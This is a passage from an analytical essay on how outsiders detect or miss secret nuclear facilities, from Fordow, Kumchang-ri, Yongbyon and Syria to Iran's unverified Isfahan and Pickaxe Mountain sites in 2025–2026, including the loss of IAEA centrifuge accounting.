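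Fordow's size also casts doubt on Iran's explanation. Iran called Fordow a pilot plant, but it already had one at Natanz and did not seem to be preparing Fordow for the small test cascades used there. Barzashka argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* that Fordow was also too small to back up Natanz. She thought it would make sense as one of several plants, and Iran did announce plans for ten more on 29 November 2009, two days after the board's resolution.

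That objection is weaker if we compare Fordow with Natanz as it actually was. Iran had 3,000 centrifuges installed in 2007, according to an American intelligence assessment cited in BASIC's *Iran announces it will enrich uranium to higher level*. In November 2009 Natanz had more than 8,000 but was feeding uranium into only 3,936. A plant with 3,000 centrifuges could have replaced everything Iran had in 2007, when Iran says it chose the site, or about three-quarters of what was running two years later. Fordow was too small to play a serious role in fueling power reactors, but its size fits a backup for the early Natanz about as well as it fits a small bomb plant.

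### Porter's argument and the 2007 intelligence estimate

Gareth Porter, writing for IPS, accepted Iran's chronology and argued that Iran had stopped giving early notice of new plants because it feared an American attack. The United States had sent a second aircraft carrier group toward the Persian Gulf around the start of 2007, and on 27 March it began a large naval exercise there. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code. Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician in the governing coalition, said on 3 April that Iran should not volunteer information about its nuclear sites, because the Americans might misuse it.

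The threats were real, and Taraghi's statement is good evidence that some Iranian politicians thought this way. But Iran's cabinet announced the suspension two days before the exercise, in response to the Security Council's involvement, and Iran gave the same reason again in 2014. Fear of attack may have contributed, since the American buildup had begun months earlier. But that fear would also have been a reason to hide a bomb plant, so even if Porter was right about the motive, we can infer little from it about what Fordow was for.

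Porter had better evidence in the National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program, a joint assessment whose main findings the US intelligence agencies published in November 2007. The agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and that its secret enrichment work had probably stopped then and "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". Porter took this to mean that the agencies had no evidence of a second enrichment plant, and an intelligence source told him that the full text mentioned none. That seemed hard to reconcile with officials' statement in 2009 that they knew Iran had started building the plant before March 2007.

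Porter found a real inconsistency, but it doesn't show that Iran's date was right. The estimate records what the agencies believed in November 2007. Britain passed on its inside information about the plant in 2008, and what the agencies learned afterward could have changed their view of earlier events. The archive, which Porter could not have known about in 2009, supports the first part of the estimate, that Iran had a weapons program until 2003, but counts against his claim that Iran began the enrichment plant only after March 2007.

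In prepared answers from September 2009, the government said that Fordow did not "in and of itself" contradict the estimate, and that the agencies still believed Iran had halted its weapons program. The answers do not fully explain why, but they suggest a reason. The agencies regarded Fordow as a project of the civilian AEOI, and said that Iran could use it either for centrifuge research or to make weapon-grade uranium. Having that option did not prove that Iran had resumed designing a bomb.

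This works for bomb design but is harder to reconcile with the estimate's wording. As Crail noted, the estimate defined a nuclear weapons program to include secret enrichment work as well as weapon design, so a hidden enrichment plant should have counted. Barzashka and Oelrich saw two possible explanations. Either the United States had not been sure in 2007 what Iran was building, or construction had started after the estimate appeared. The first fits the later reports about the British source but is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the United States had known the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". The second would contradict the White House.

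Later evidence has cast more doubt on the estimate. In February 2010 the IAEA said that some activities relevant to weapons seemed to have continued beyond 2004, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Cites Possible Iran Warhead Efforts*. A monograph published by FDD (2019), a Washington research group that favors a hard line on Iran, says that the archive makes the 2007 judgment appear incorrect. The archive's papers on Fordow do not show this, because they end with the Amad Plan. Only the inspectors' suspicions about the second hall suggest that Iran was still preparing to make weapon-grade uranium at Fordow in 2009.

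## False alarms and plants found late

Outsiders found Natanz and Fordow while Iran was still building them, but two successes can't show how often this kind of search works. To judge that, we also need to consider false alarms and plants that nobody recognized for years. Several of the false alarms came from the NCRI, which kept reporting alleged secret sites long after 2002.

### The exiles' record

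| Announced | What the NCRI alleged | What has become known since |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Kala-Electric in Tehran is a front for Natanz | Correct; Iran also tested centrifuges with uranium there |
| May 2003 | Two small laboratories support Natanz | Iran admitted to laser enrichment at one of them, Lashkar Ab'ad |
| July 2003 | Enrichment at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran | Inspectors visited and saw none |
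| December 2005 | Four tunnel complexes belong to the nuclear program | One was near Qom and may have been Fordow |
| September 2010 | An enrichment plant in a mountain near Abyek | Never confirmed |
| 2011 | A factory has made parts for over 100,000 centrifuges | Output never confirmed |
| July 2013 | A nuclear site under a mountain near Damavand | Never confirmed |
| February 2015 | Enrichment research at "Lavizan-3" in Tehran | Very probably false |

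The group's early claims were good. In May 2003 a senior UN official told Digges (2003) that the group seemed to have "very solid and insider information." An official from the group said that month that Iran had already installed several centrifuges at one of the two laboratories. The equipment at Lashkar Ab'ad turned out to be lasers, and Iran had used them to process 22 kilograms of uranium metal, according to the IAEA. The group had identified the right place but the wrong technology, much as it had at Natanz. Iran dismantled the lasers that May.

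The later claims did much worse. In the 2005 announcement, described in Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010), the group named three other complexes along with the tunnels near Qom, so the announcement is less impressive than the tunnels alone suggest. The factory was plausible, since Iran had to be making its centrifuges somewhere, but the group's figures are inconsistent. In the statement reproduced by Iran Watch, it said the factory had made 200 centrifuge bases a day for four and a half years. Even with weekends off, that would be more than 200,000, about twice the total it gave.

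It isn't clear why the record got worse. If a foreign intelligence service supplied the early information, it may have stopped. Iran may have caught the group's own sources, or there may have been fewer secret plants left to name. The group still relies on its early success. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *NCRI to Expose Tehran's New, Secret Nuclear Warhead Development Efforts* (2025), which invited reporters to hear about new sites, cites Natanz as a credential.

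Some sites can no longer be checked. In 2004 inspectors reached Lavizan-Shian, a suspect site in Tehran, and found that Iran had removed the buildings and scraped the ground. Iran blamed a dispute between the city and the Defense Ministry and produced documents to support this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the inspectors' samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that any traces would have been very hard to find after the clearing. Inspectors had still been able to get an answer from the dust at Kalaye, which Iran had only renovated.

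### The tunnel near Abyek

On 9 September 2010, Alireza Jafarzadeh and Soona Samsami, former representatives of the NCRI, announced that Iran was building another secret enrichment plant near Abyek, west of Tehran. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian uranium enrichment site revealed*, they said that the Defense Ministry was in charge and that construction had begun in 2005, had cost $100 million so far, and was about 85 percent complete. A 200-meter tunnel supposedly led to three centrifuge halls. They showed satellite photographs of the entrances and cited sources inside the regime.

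The photographs showed a tunnel, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Analysis of New Covert Uranium Enrichment Plant Construction Claims* (2010), published the same day, concluded that its purpose "cannot be determined." Iran always has many tunnels under construction, and anyone can see them on Google Earth. Only the unnamed sources connected this one with centrifuges, and the Institute distrusted them because so many of the group's earlier claims had been unsubstantiated, exaggerated or wrong. Jafarzadeh also said that a plant needs 80 meters of rock above it to block radioactive emissions and this mountain provided 100. That argument was weak because centrifuge plants leak so little.

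Still, there were reasons to take the claim seriously. Fordow had become public a year earlier. Iran had since announced ten more plants and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, boasted that it would start on two of them in 2010. The Institute thought the IAEA would be justified in asking to see a range of tunnels, perhaps including this one. Iran denied the accusation, according to a headline in a press digest from the U.S. Department of Defense (2010). The exiles said they had given their information to the IAEA and the US government, but neither has publicly confirmed it.

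A plant that was 85 percent finished in 2010 should have started up long ago, so the years without further news of it count against the claim. They don't disprove it, because Iran could have begun building a plant there and then abandoned it.

### Lavizan-3

The NCRI's next major claim, made on 24 February 2015, was easier to check. The group said that Iran had been enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges since 2008 in underground laboratories on a military base in northeastern Tehran. AFP's *Iran opposition unveils 'secret' Tehran nuclear site* (2015) reports that the group cited highly placed sources and showed satellite images from Google Maps. The group also showed a photograph of a vault door, 40 centimeters thick and supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation.

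A website soon reported that the picture of the door came from an Iranian manufacturer's online catalog. The National Council of Resistance of Iran (2015) replied that its sources had supplied the picture long before the company posted it. It said Kalaye Electric had ordered four such doors in 2005 for about $30,000 each, and that workers had lowered them down an elevator shaft by crane. But it also said the photograph was taken before the door left the workshop, so by the group's own account the picture did not show anything at Lavizan-3.

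In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student, compared the claim with a decade of satellite images. He found no electrical substation, no tunnel for trucks and no vehicles on the grounds. In winter images he saw no patches of melted snow where warm air from underground halls might have escaped. He added that lead shielding made little sense, because a few sheets of paper stop the alpha particles that uranium emits.

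Some of these objections are weak. A research laboratory doesn't need its own substation or a road tunnel, and a dozen or so images spread over ten years could easily miss a delivery. Baxter's strongest objection was that the ground had not changed since 2004. The NCRI said Iran had built the halls between 2004 and 2008, and it is hard to dig underground halls without disturbing the surface or leaving a pile of earth.

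Jeffrey Lewis and the journalist Paul-Anton Krüger then found someone who had recently visited the site. It was a facility for making identity documents, as Iran had said. A visitor to the offices could have missed a hall underneath, but the visitor's account and the undisturbed ground together make the allegation very hard to believe. The American government already knew about the site. According to The Washington Times (2015), Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that it was on a list of facilities but "it has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility."

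The group had an obvious reason to make the claim. Negotiators were five weeks from a deadline for the framework of a nuclear deal, and Jafarzadeh said it was "absolutely senseless" to go on talking. In 2013 the group had announced the Damavand site a month after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election, and said that Rouhani had played a key role in the project. The Iran Primer's *Secret Nuclear Facility* says the group cited 50 sources in the regime. Yet the group wanted to discredit Iran's government just as much in 2002, when most of what it said about Natanz was right, so its aims are a reason to check its claims but not a way to judge whether they are true.

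The people who announce a false claim may also have gotten it from someone else. Hibbs (2013), in *Nooks and Crannies in Iran*, doubted that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Damavand and noted that the exiles had not named any specific nuclear purpose for the site. He suspected that people connected to foreign intelligence agencies had leaked the location so that Iran could no longer use it. He had heard that Western governments had identified about a dozen places where Iran might one day put a centrifuge plant. Hibbs had no proof of a leak, but if he was right, the announcement could have stopped Iran from using the tunnel later, even though it was empty at the time.

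### The cave at Kumchang-ri

Governments have also raised false alarms without information from exiles. In 1998 the United States was using satellites to watch a large underground project at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, about 40 kilometers from the Yongbyon nuclear center. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its plutonium work at Yongbyon in return for economic and diplomatic concessions, so a second reactor at Kumchang-ri would have violated the agreement.

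Analysts had reasons to be suspicious. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines there since 1989, and the military construction crew that built Yongbyon was also working on the site. Some analysts thought the dams and pipes could be part of a reactor's cooling system. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was certain. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser at the time, recalled in a CNN article (2013) that its analysts said the hole was "perfectly suited for a nuclear reactor." The CIA was more skeptical, and another official saw possible innocent explanations for nearly all of the DIA's evidence.

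The dispute became public on 17 August 1998, when the New York Times reported that intelligence analysts believed North Korea was building a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. The Defense Department denied the story, but the press largely ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*. The estimates then grew. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* records a South Korean opposition politician's claim that the North would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the wiring, a dam and the presence of elite engineers as proof.

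North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. After four rounds of talks, it settled in March 1999 for an American project to improve its potato harvest, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Fourteen Americans went underground from 20 to 22 May. They measured and filmed every tunnel at the main complex and crossed the area several times by routes they had chosen themselves, according to the State Department's report, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and they found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The U.S. government concluded that the layout did not suit a plutonium reactor, although North Korea could convert the site with substantial changes. A second team found the site unchanged and empty a year later, according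 to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

Skeptics suggested that North Korea had cleared the site before the visit, since satellite images had shown more vehicles and people there. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* quotes the State Department's reply that construction had not reached the stage when equipment would arrive. The bare rock supports this, because North Korea could have driven machines away but could hardly have removed finished floors, foundations and wiring without leaving marks. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for.

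The cost of the visit depends on how we count the food aid. NTI says that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million, the sum it had first asked for. The American government insisted that the food was humanitarian, and it had already given 500,000 tons in 1998, before there was any agreement on access. The visit can therefore explain at most the extra 100,000 tons, so it would have cost up to about $50 million at NTI's price, in addition to the potatoes.

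The suspicion also nearly led Congress to stop funding the Agreed Framework, and afterward many officials were warier of intelligence on North Korea. Gary Samore had urged the White House to take the site seriously, and he called that the biggest mistake of his career in government.

### The centrifuges at Yongbyon

While Washington was arguing about a cave, North Korea was working on a different route to the bomb, uranium enrichment. The United States accused it in October 2002 of having a secret enrichment program. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, claimed in an internal report that without its intelligence the United States "would have been unaware" of the program, according to The Washington Times (2016). The agency was praising its own work, but the claim is believable because enrichment leaves so little for a satellite to see. Purchases also revealed the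 program. American and UN officials identified a North Korean trading company, Namchongang, as a buyer of centrifuge equipment, including vacuum pumps from Japan.

Outsiders had known of North Korea's enrichment program for eight years when the country invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to Yongbyon. On 12 November 2010 he looked through the windows of an observation deck and saw more than a thousand centrifuges. He had expected a few small cascades at most. His hosts said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges and that construction had started in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors.

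The plant was in a building that had once made reactor fuel, at the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Satellites could see its new blue roof but not what was under it. If the hosts told the truth about the date, North Korea installed the plant in about 19 months, and nobody outside the country could say where it was until the hosts showed it to Hecker. He doubted they could have worked so quickly without earlier work somewhere else. If he was right, the hall he saw was not the first, and North Korea had kept an older site hidden for longer.

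Kangson, a complex outside Pyongyang, became publicly known in 2018 as a suspected enrichment plant. American officials believed that it could enrich twice as much uranium as Yongbyon. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that it looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. Specialists had been studying pictures of the outside for years when North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall in 2024. The IAEA judged the images consistent with Kangson's main building.

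North Korea chose what to show Hecker and when, so his visit was a disclosure rather than a discovery. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), Torrey Froscher, a retired CIA analyst, writes more broadly that outsiders now know far more about the program, "but mostly it is what they [the North Koreans] want us to know."

### The Syrian reactor

Syria secretly built a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed on 6 September 2007. American intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that Syria had started building it in 2001 with North Korean help. The officials had suspected nuclear cooperation between the two countries for several years, but they learned only in 2005 that it involved a project in the eastern region of Deir ez-Zor. They searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building in a valley near the Euphrates.

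Analysts could not tell what the building was. The Syrians had covered the reactor's distinctive shape with plain walls and a flat roof, and had not built the kind of heavy defenses that drew the CIA's attention to Fordow. In the spring of 2007, photographs taken inside and outside the building, which most accounts say Israel obtained, showed a reactor closely resembling the one at Yongbyon. By then it was nearly ready to run. Analysts identified the reactor about six years after construction began, and had known about the building for the last two of those years.

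The IAEA did worse, through little fault of its own. Syria had cleared and leveled the site by October 2007, according to the IAEA (2010), months before ElBaradei told the agency's board about the allegation on 2 June 2008. Inspectors who visited that June still found processed natural uranium in their samples. Syria said the uranium must have come from Israel's missiles and that the site had too little water and electricity for a reactor. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria* (2008) reports that the inspectors found enough of both. The agency complained that the bombing and the late information had "severely hampered" its work. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

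### Why the errors need different remedies

Analysts could see the site at Kumchang-ri clearly but disagreed about what North Korea meant to put there, so more photographs would not have helped much. *North Korea Nuclear Goals* (Jehl and Sanger, 2005) quotes Arthur Brown, a former head of CIA operations in Asia, as saying that the country had "hundreds, thousands of holes in the ground." To learn what such a site is for, someone has to go inside or an insider has to explain it.

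Inspectors can't visit every possible site. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA before ElBaradei, said in 1992 that it could not inspect "every nook and cranny in a large country." The Institute argued in 2010 that the number of suspicious tunnels in Iran was "not unmanageable." Both may be right, since Blix meant a whole country and the Institute meant only tunnels that would suit a centrifuge plant. But a short list of tunnels helps only if the state lets inspectors in and the plant is in a tunnel.

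The hall at Yongbyon would not have been on such a list. Analysts need other evidence, such as a purchase or an intercepted message, to give them a reason to examine an ordinary building. At Lavizan-3, by contrast, the NCRI supplied a precise location and a purpose, but the claim lacked a check by someone with no stake in the answer. The most useful evidence there was the state of the ground before and after the alleged digging, which the group had not chosen to show.

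Correcting one kind of error can also produce another. In early 2005 American analysts saw more tunneling in the Kilju region of North Korea, and some warned that a nuclear test was near. According to Jehl and Sanger, the DIA and the Energy Department were among the first to raise the alarm, and both had missed the preparations for India's tests in 1998. Officials also talked of a reviewing stand for dignitaries, which apparently didn't exist. They had overlooked a real one before a North Korean missile test in 1998. The CIA, which had been criticized for overestimating Iraq's weapons, thought a test was unlikely. No test came that year, but in October 2006 North Korea exploded its first bomb in the same region.

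### Plants that nobody has found

The share of secret plants that outsiders find can't be calculated, because the number still undiscovered is unknown. Suppose outsiders found four: Natanz, Fordow, the Yongbyon hall and the Syrian reactor. The success rate is 100 percent if those were the only ones, but 50 percent if states built four more that nobody has noticed. The published record would look the same in both cases. The Yongbyon hall also doesn't really belong among the successes, since North Korea revealed it.

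The delays have the same problem. We can calculate six years for Syria only because somebody eventually found the reactor. A plant that has stayed hidden for 20 years doesn't enter the average, so the known cases make detection look faster than it is. Even large programs can be missing. In Iraq, inspectors missed one that had cost a billion dollars, as Hibbs recalls, and without the 1991 Gulf War it might have stayed undiscovered for years longer.

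We don't know the number of false alarms either. Kumchang-ri is famous because the story leaked and a team went to look. Intelligence agencies presumably discard many other suspicions without telling anyone, and they may know of real sites they have chosen not to reveal, as they did with Fordow. Unconfirmed claims, such as the one about Abyek, can't be counted as either false alarms or real sites.

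## Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, 2025 to 2026: known to exist, not inspected

Iran itself announced two of its current underground projects, yet outsiders know less about them than they knew about Fordow a month after it became public. Iran has told the IAEA that it has a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency doesn't know exactly where it is. At Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, satellite images show every entrance, but no inspector has ever gone in.

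### The plant at Isfahan

Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place.

The inspectors had a date but apparently did not know where the plant was, and they presumably expected Iranian officials to take them there. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, a report by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso that the Institute published five months after the war, says that Iran gave no details when it announced the plant. That November the IAEA did not know the plant's precise location, whether it held nuclear material or whether the attacks had affected it.

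A year later, in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 seen by Reuters, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. It was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans.

Most outsiders suspect that the new plant is in a tunnel complex in a mountain just north of Isfahan's main nuclear site. Diplomats have told Reuters they believe it is there, and CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also considers the complex the likely location. Iran built the tunnels in about 2005 and originally told the IAEA that they would protect sensitive material and equipment from attack. American cruise missiles hit the entrances in June 2025. Iran then strengthened the northern entrance and put two thick barriers in front of it, apparently to stop missiles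 from flying straight in. Albright and colleagues conclude that the tunnels are the most likely place to hold something extremely valuable, possibly the new plant, the highly enriched uranium, or both.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in these tunnels. The uranium alone could explain the barriers, because Iran would want to protect the tunnels even if the plant were somewhere else.

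The IAEA also does not know how much of a plant exists. The hall could be empty or full of centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges likely survived the strikes, possibly at an enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited.

### What satellites show at Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is less than 2 kilometers south of the Natanz enrichment plant. In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, damaged the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Salehi, who was again head of the AEOI, then announced Iran's original plan for the site, which was to build a larger hall inside the mountain. In 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to carry out nuclear activities there, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. Iran has since given the agency no information about those activities.

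As with the parts workshop in Tehran, the safeguards agreement would not require Iran to declare a hall that only assembles centrifuges, but Iran would have to declare an enrichment plant in the same tunnels. Albright and colleagues say that several years ago the Institute judged from the estimated size of the halls that the mountain could hold such a plant.

CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* combines six years of satellite radar with ordinary photographs. The radar works day or night, in any weather, and records how strongly the ground reflects its pulses. Flat desert looks dark, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright, so comparing images over time shows where people have been working. The analysts distinguish three phases.

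| Period | What the images show | How CSIS interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Heavy construction and much newly exposed soil | Excavation and road building |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, except in late 2025 | A period of consolidation |
| From January 2026 | The most road activity in the site's history, new concrete, less bare soil and shrinking heaps of excavated rock | Work has probably moved from digging to fitting out the inside |

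The mountain has two tunnel entrances on the east side, two on the west and one on the south. Iran has extended some of them outward and covered the extensions with rock and soil. A wall encloses the whole base of the mountain. Albright and colleagues say that Iran started the wall in early 2025, before the war. The wall is therefore poor evidence that the war gave the mountain a new purpose. It first looked like a response to the war because CSIS dated it by comparing images from the end of June and the end of September 2025.

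The wall also encloses an older tunnel complex from 2007, which Iran has never explained. A picture from 18 June 2025, during the war, shows a truck leaving the area, and Iran later buried the entrances under concrete, soil and rock. Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran may have moved enriched uranium there from Natanz. One truck with unknown contents is weak evidence for that, though Iran would have a reason to bury the entrances if it were protecting something inside.

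Published estimates of the halls' depth range from 80 to 137 meters. CSIS warns that some of these estimates rely on the volume of rock Iran has removed, even though a tunnel that slopes downward produces as large a heap as a level one.

CSIS doubts that Iran is enriching uranium in the mountain yet. Construction is still going on, security inside the perimeter has not increased, and the analysts saw only construction vehicles. The vehicles are the weakest evidence, because a truck delivering centrifuges can look the same as one delivering cement. The pace of construction is better established, and it stayed high even after a June 2026 memorandum with the United States in which Iran promised to keep its nuclear program as it was.

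### The centrifuges that Iran may have moved

Israeli intelligence has concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in the fall of 2025. Norman, Peled and Ward reported this in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 (*Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*), citing Israeli and American officials. Israel shared the assessment with Washington but has published no evidence. According to Ynet's summary, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been trying to persuade President Donald Trump to resume large-scale strikes on Iran, so Israel had a reason to emphasize the threat.

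Other statements only partly support the claim. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges going into the site. It adds that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, which suggests that the agencies did not yet have that proof. *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Trump on 21 July whether Iran had moved centrifuges there, he replied, "They may have, we don't have it on record." Either American agencies had not confirmed the Israeli assessment, or Trump was speaking loosely.

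Albright told the Wall Street Journal that the transfer was "likely". But his assessment from November 2025, when the centrifuges should have been arriving or already inside, described the tunnels as unfinished and did not mention a transfer. He had evidently seen no sign of one in the satellite images at the time. CSIS says its images can neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim.

Grossi was equally cautious in September 2026, saying that there were signs of movement around the site but that the IAEA had no "concrete information" about what was happening there, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). Four days later Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson called reports of activity baseless, according to Ammon News' *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless* (2026). If he meant construction too, the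 satellite images contradict him. A year earlier Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said that satellite images could not establish what was happening inside the mountain and that inspectors should go and look. He was right about the images, but Iran has not let inspectors in.

Even if Israel is right about the centrifuges, Iran may only be storing them. Analysts cited by Ynet suggest that it could have moved surviving machines to protect them from further attacks. Storage takes little more than floor space, whereas an enrichment plant also needs piping, power, cooling and a supply of UF6. Nobody has been able to check Israel's claim on site, as inspectors did at Fordow when they compared the governments' description with the halls about a month after the public announcement.

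The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, and fighting resumed on 7 July after a ceasefire. *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Gambrell, 2026) reported that month that the mountain remained untouched. The threats continued in early November, when the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV was still arguing in *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that no available weapon could reach the halls.

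### How inspectors lost count of the centrifuges

The Israeli claim is harder to judge because no one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges the country has made. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA continuously monitored the production of key parts, including rotors and the flexible joints between them, called bellows. Inspectors could therefore check whether the number of centrifuges at declared plants matched the number Iran had built.

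Iran ended this arrangement in February 2021 and had removed the last of the deal's surveillance equipment by June 2022. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) reports that the IAEA has said it will not be possible to restore the missing knowledge. When asked in 2023 whether Iran could have diverted centrifuges, Grossi answered, "We don't know." An inventory of centrifuges can't be reliable if its starting count isn't, and the same would be true of an inventory of AI chips.

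Iran Watch has estimated how many centrifuges Iran could have hidden. It takes the number of advanced centrifuges installed in May 2025 and subtracts the number that Iran had installed, or was installing, at declared sites when monitoring ended. The difference is the minimum Iran must have produced in between. Iran Watch then assumes that Iran made 10 percent more and set them aside.

| Model | February 2021 | May 2025 | Minimum produced | Extra 10 percent |
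|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 690 | 7,060 | 6,370 | 637 |
| IR-4 | 300 | 4,321 | 4,021 | 402 |
| IR-6 | 302 | 3,256 | 2,954 | 295 |
| Total | 1,292 | 14,637 | 13,345 | 1,334 |

The subtraction is sound, but the 10 percent is an assumption, and Iran Watch offers no evidence that Iran hid any centrifuges. The number hidden would be about 270 at 2 percent, too few for a plant of much size, and more than 3,300 at 25 percent, enough to fill one the size of Fordow. The calculation also leaves out machines that broke and had to be replaced, so Iran probably produced more than the minimum.

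Still, 1,334 machines would matter. Iran usually puts 174 advanced centrifuges in a cascade, so the hidden machines would fill three cascades of the IR-2m, two of the IR-4 and one of the IR-6, or 1,044 centrifuges in all, with some left over. A plant with these six cascades is the smallest that Iran Watch considers. It would cover about two and a half basketball courts and could do about 4,600 separative work units a year, almost twice what 3,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges could do at the output they achieved at Natanz.

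How fast such a plant could produce weapon-grade uranium depends mostly on what Iran feeds into it. Iran Watch calculates that the plant would need about 45 days to make enough for five bombs if it started with 167 kilograms of UF6 enriched to 60 percent. It would need more than four years if it started with natural uranium. These are theoretical minimums that exclude the time needed to build the plant. The 45-day estimate also depends on Iran having access to more than a third of its 60 percent stockpile, much of which the IAEA believes is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

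Iran might also salvage centrifuges from the bombed plants, but machines it had never installed would be a more promising source, and inspectors can't count those. Nearly 4,000 advanced machines were installed but not running when the war began, and Iran Watch thinks they were less vulnerable than machines spinning at full speed when the power failed. But the site-by-site figures in Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) imply that about 3,200 of them were in the main plant at Natanz, where Albright and colleagues think American bunker-busting bombs went directly into the underground hall.

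### Whether the strikes made Iran harder to watch

Soon after the June 2025 strikes, *Unintended consequence*, an article in the Australian policy institute journal The Strategist, argued that the bombing had left outsiders less able to see Iran's nuclear work. Inspectors had visited Natanz and Fordow, satellites had watched them, and spies knew whose calls to intercept and whom to recruit. If Iran moved the work to smaller secret sites, foreign agencies would have to start again.

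This is only partly right, because inspectors lost track of centrifuge production four years before the attacks of June 2025. They could still check the enriched uranium until Iran suspended its cooperation after the attacks.

Inspectors later regained some access, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). They still could not enter the bombed ones. The Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) quotes the agency's June 2026 report that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran. Iran chose to keep the inspectors out, but it is hard to believe that it would have done so at that moment if it had not been attacked.

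But there is now much less to watch. The Irish Times' *Some of Iran’s enriched uranium survived attacks, Israeli official says* (2025) reports that Israel, the United States and a growing number of outside experts agreed that the strikes had damaged or destroyed all of the roughly 18,000 working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. An early American assessment, however, found some centrifuges intact and estimated a setback of only months, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

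Later images support the view that the damage was severe. Five months after the war, Iran had not repaired the power supply at Natanz and had scattered 19 cooling units around the site, so the plant could not have been running. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could neither enrich uranium nor make centrifuges in significant numbers. Iran had also lost its main plant for producing UF6. Unless Iran has another such plant, any secret enrichment site would have to use the UF6 it already had.

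Iran can have far fewer centrifuges than before the war while outsiders know less about the ones that remain. If it had hidden 1,334 advanced machines before the war, they would have made up about 6 percent of its total. After the strikes, they could be most of the centrifuges that still work. Losing count of them would then matter much more, even though the bombing added none to the hidden stock.

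Foreign intelligence may partly make up for the lack of inspections. CSIS infers from the scope and precision of the 2025 attacks that American and Israeli agencies had deeply penetrated the nuclear program. Israeli strikes killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, according to an Israeli ambassador. In July 2025, Israeli officials told reporters they would almost certainly detect any attempt to recover the buried uranium.

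Events in 2026 offer some support for that confidence. Schiff reports that the United States struck tunnel entrances at Natanz days after satellite images showed vehicles there, which suggested that Iran might have gained access to the site. But everyone already watches Natanz, and good intelligence on the old program doesn't guarantee the same for a small new plant in an unknown building.

On 25 June 2025, Iranian security forces arrested more than 700 people accused of spying for Israel, according to CSIS. If some were informants, Israel has lost sources. The arrests may also make it harder for Iran to staff a secret plant with people who trust each other. Iran Watch lists infiltration by foreign intelligence among the reasons Iran might hesitate to build one.

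The American and Israeli governments may know more than the IAEA does, as they did about Fordow before 2009, and may even know where the Isfahan plant is. But an intelligence agency that has penetrated a program decides what to reveal, and outsiders can do little with an assessment they cannot check, such as the Israeli claim about Pickaxe Mountain.

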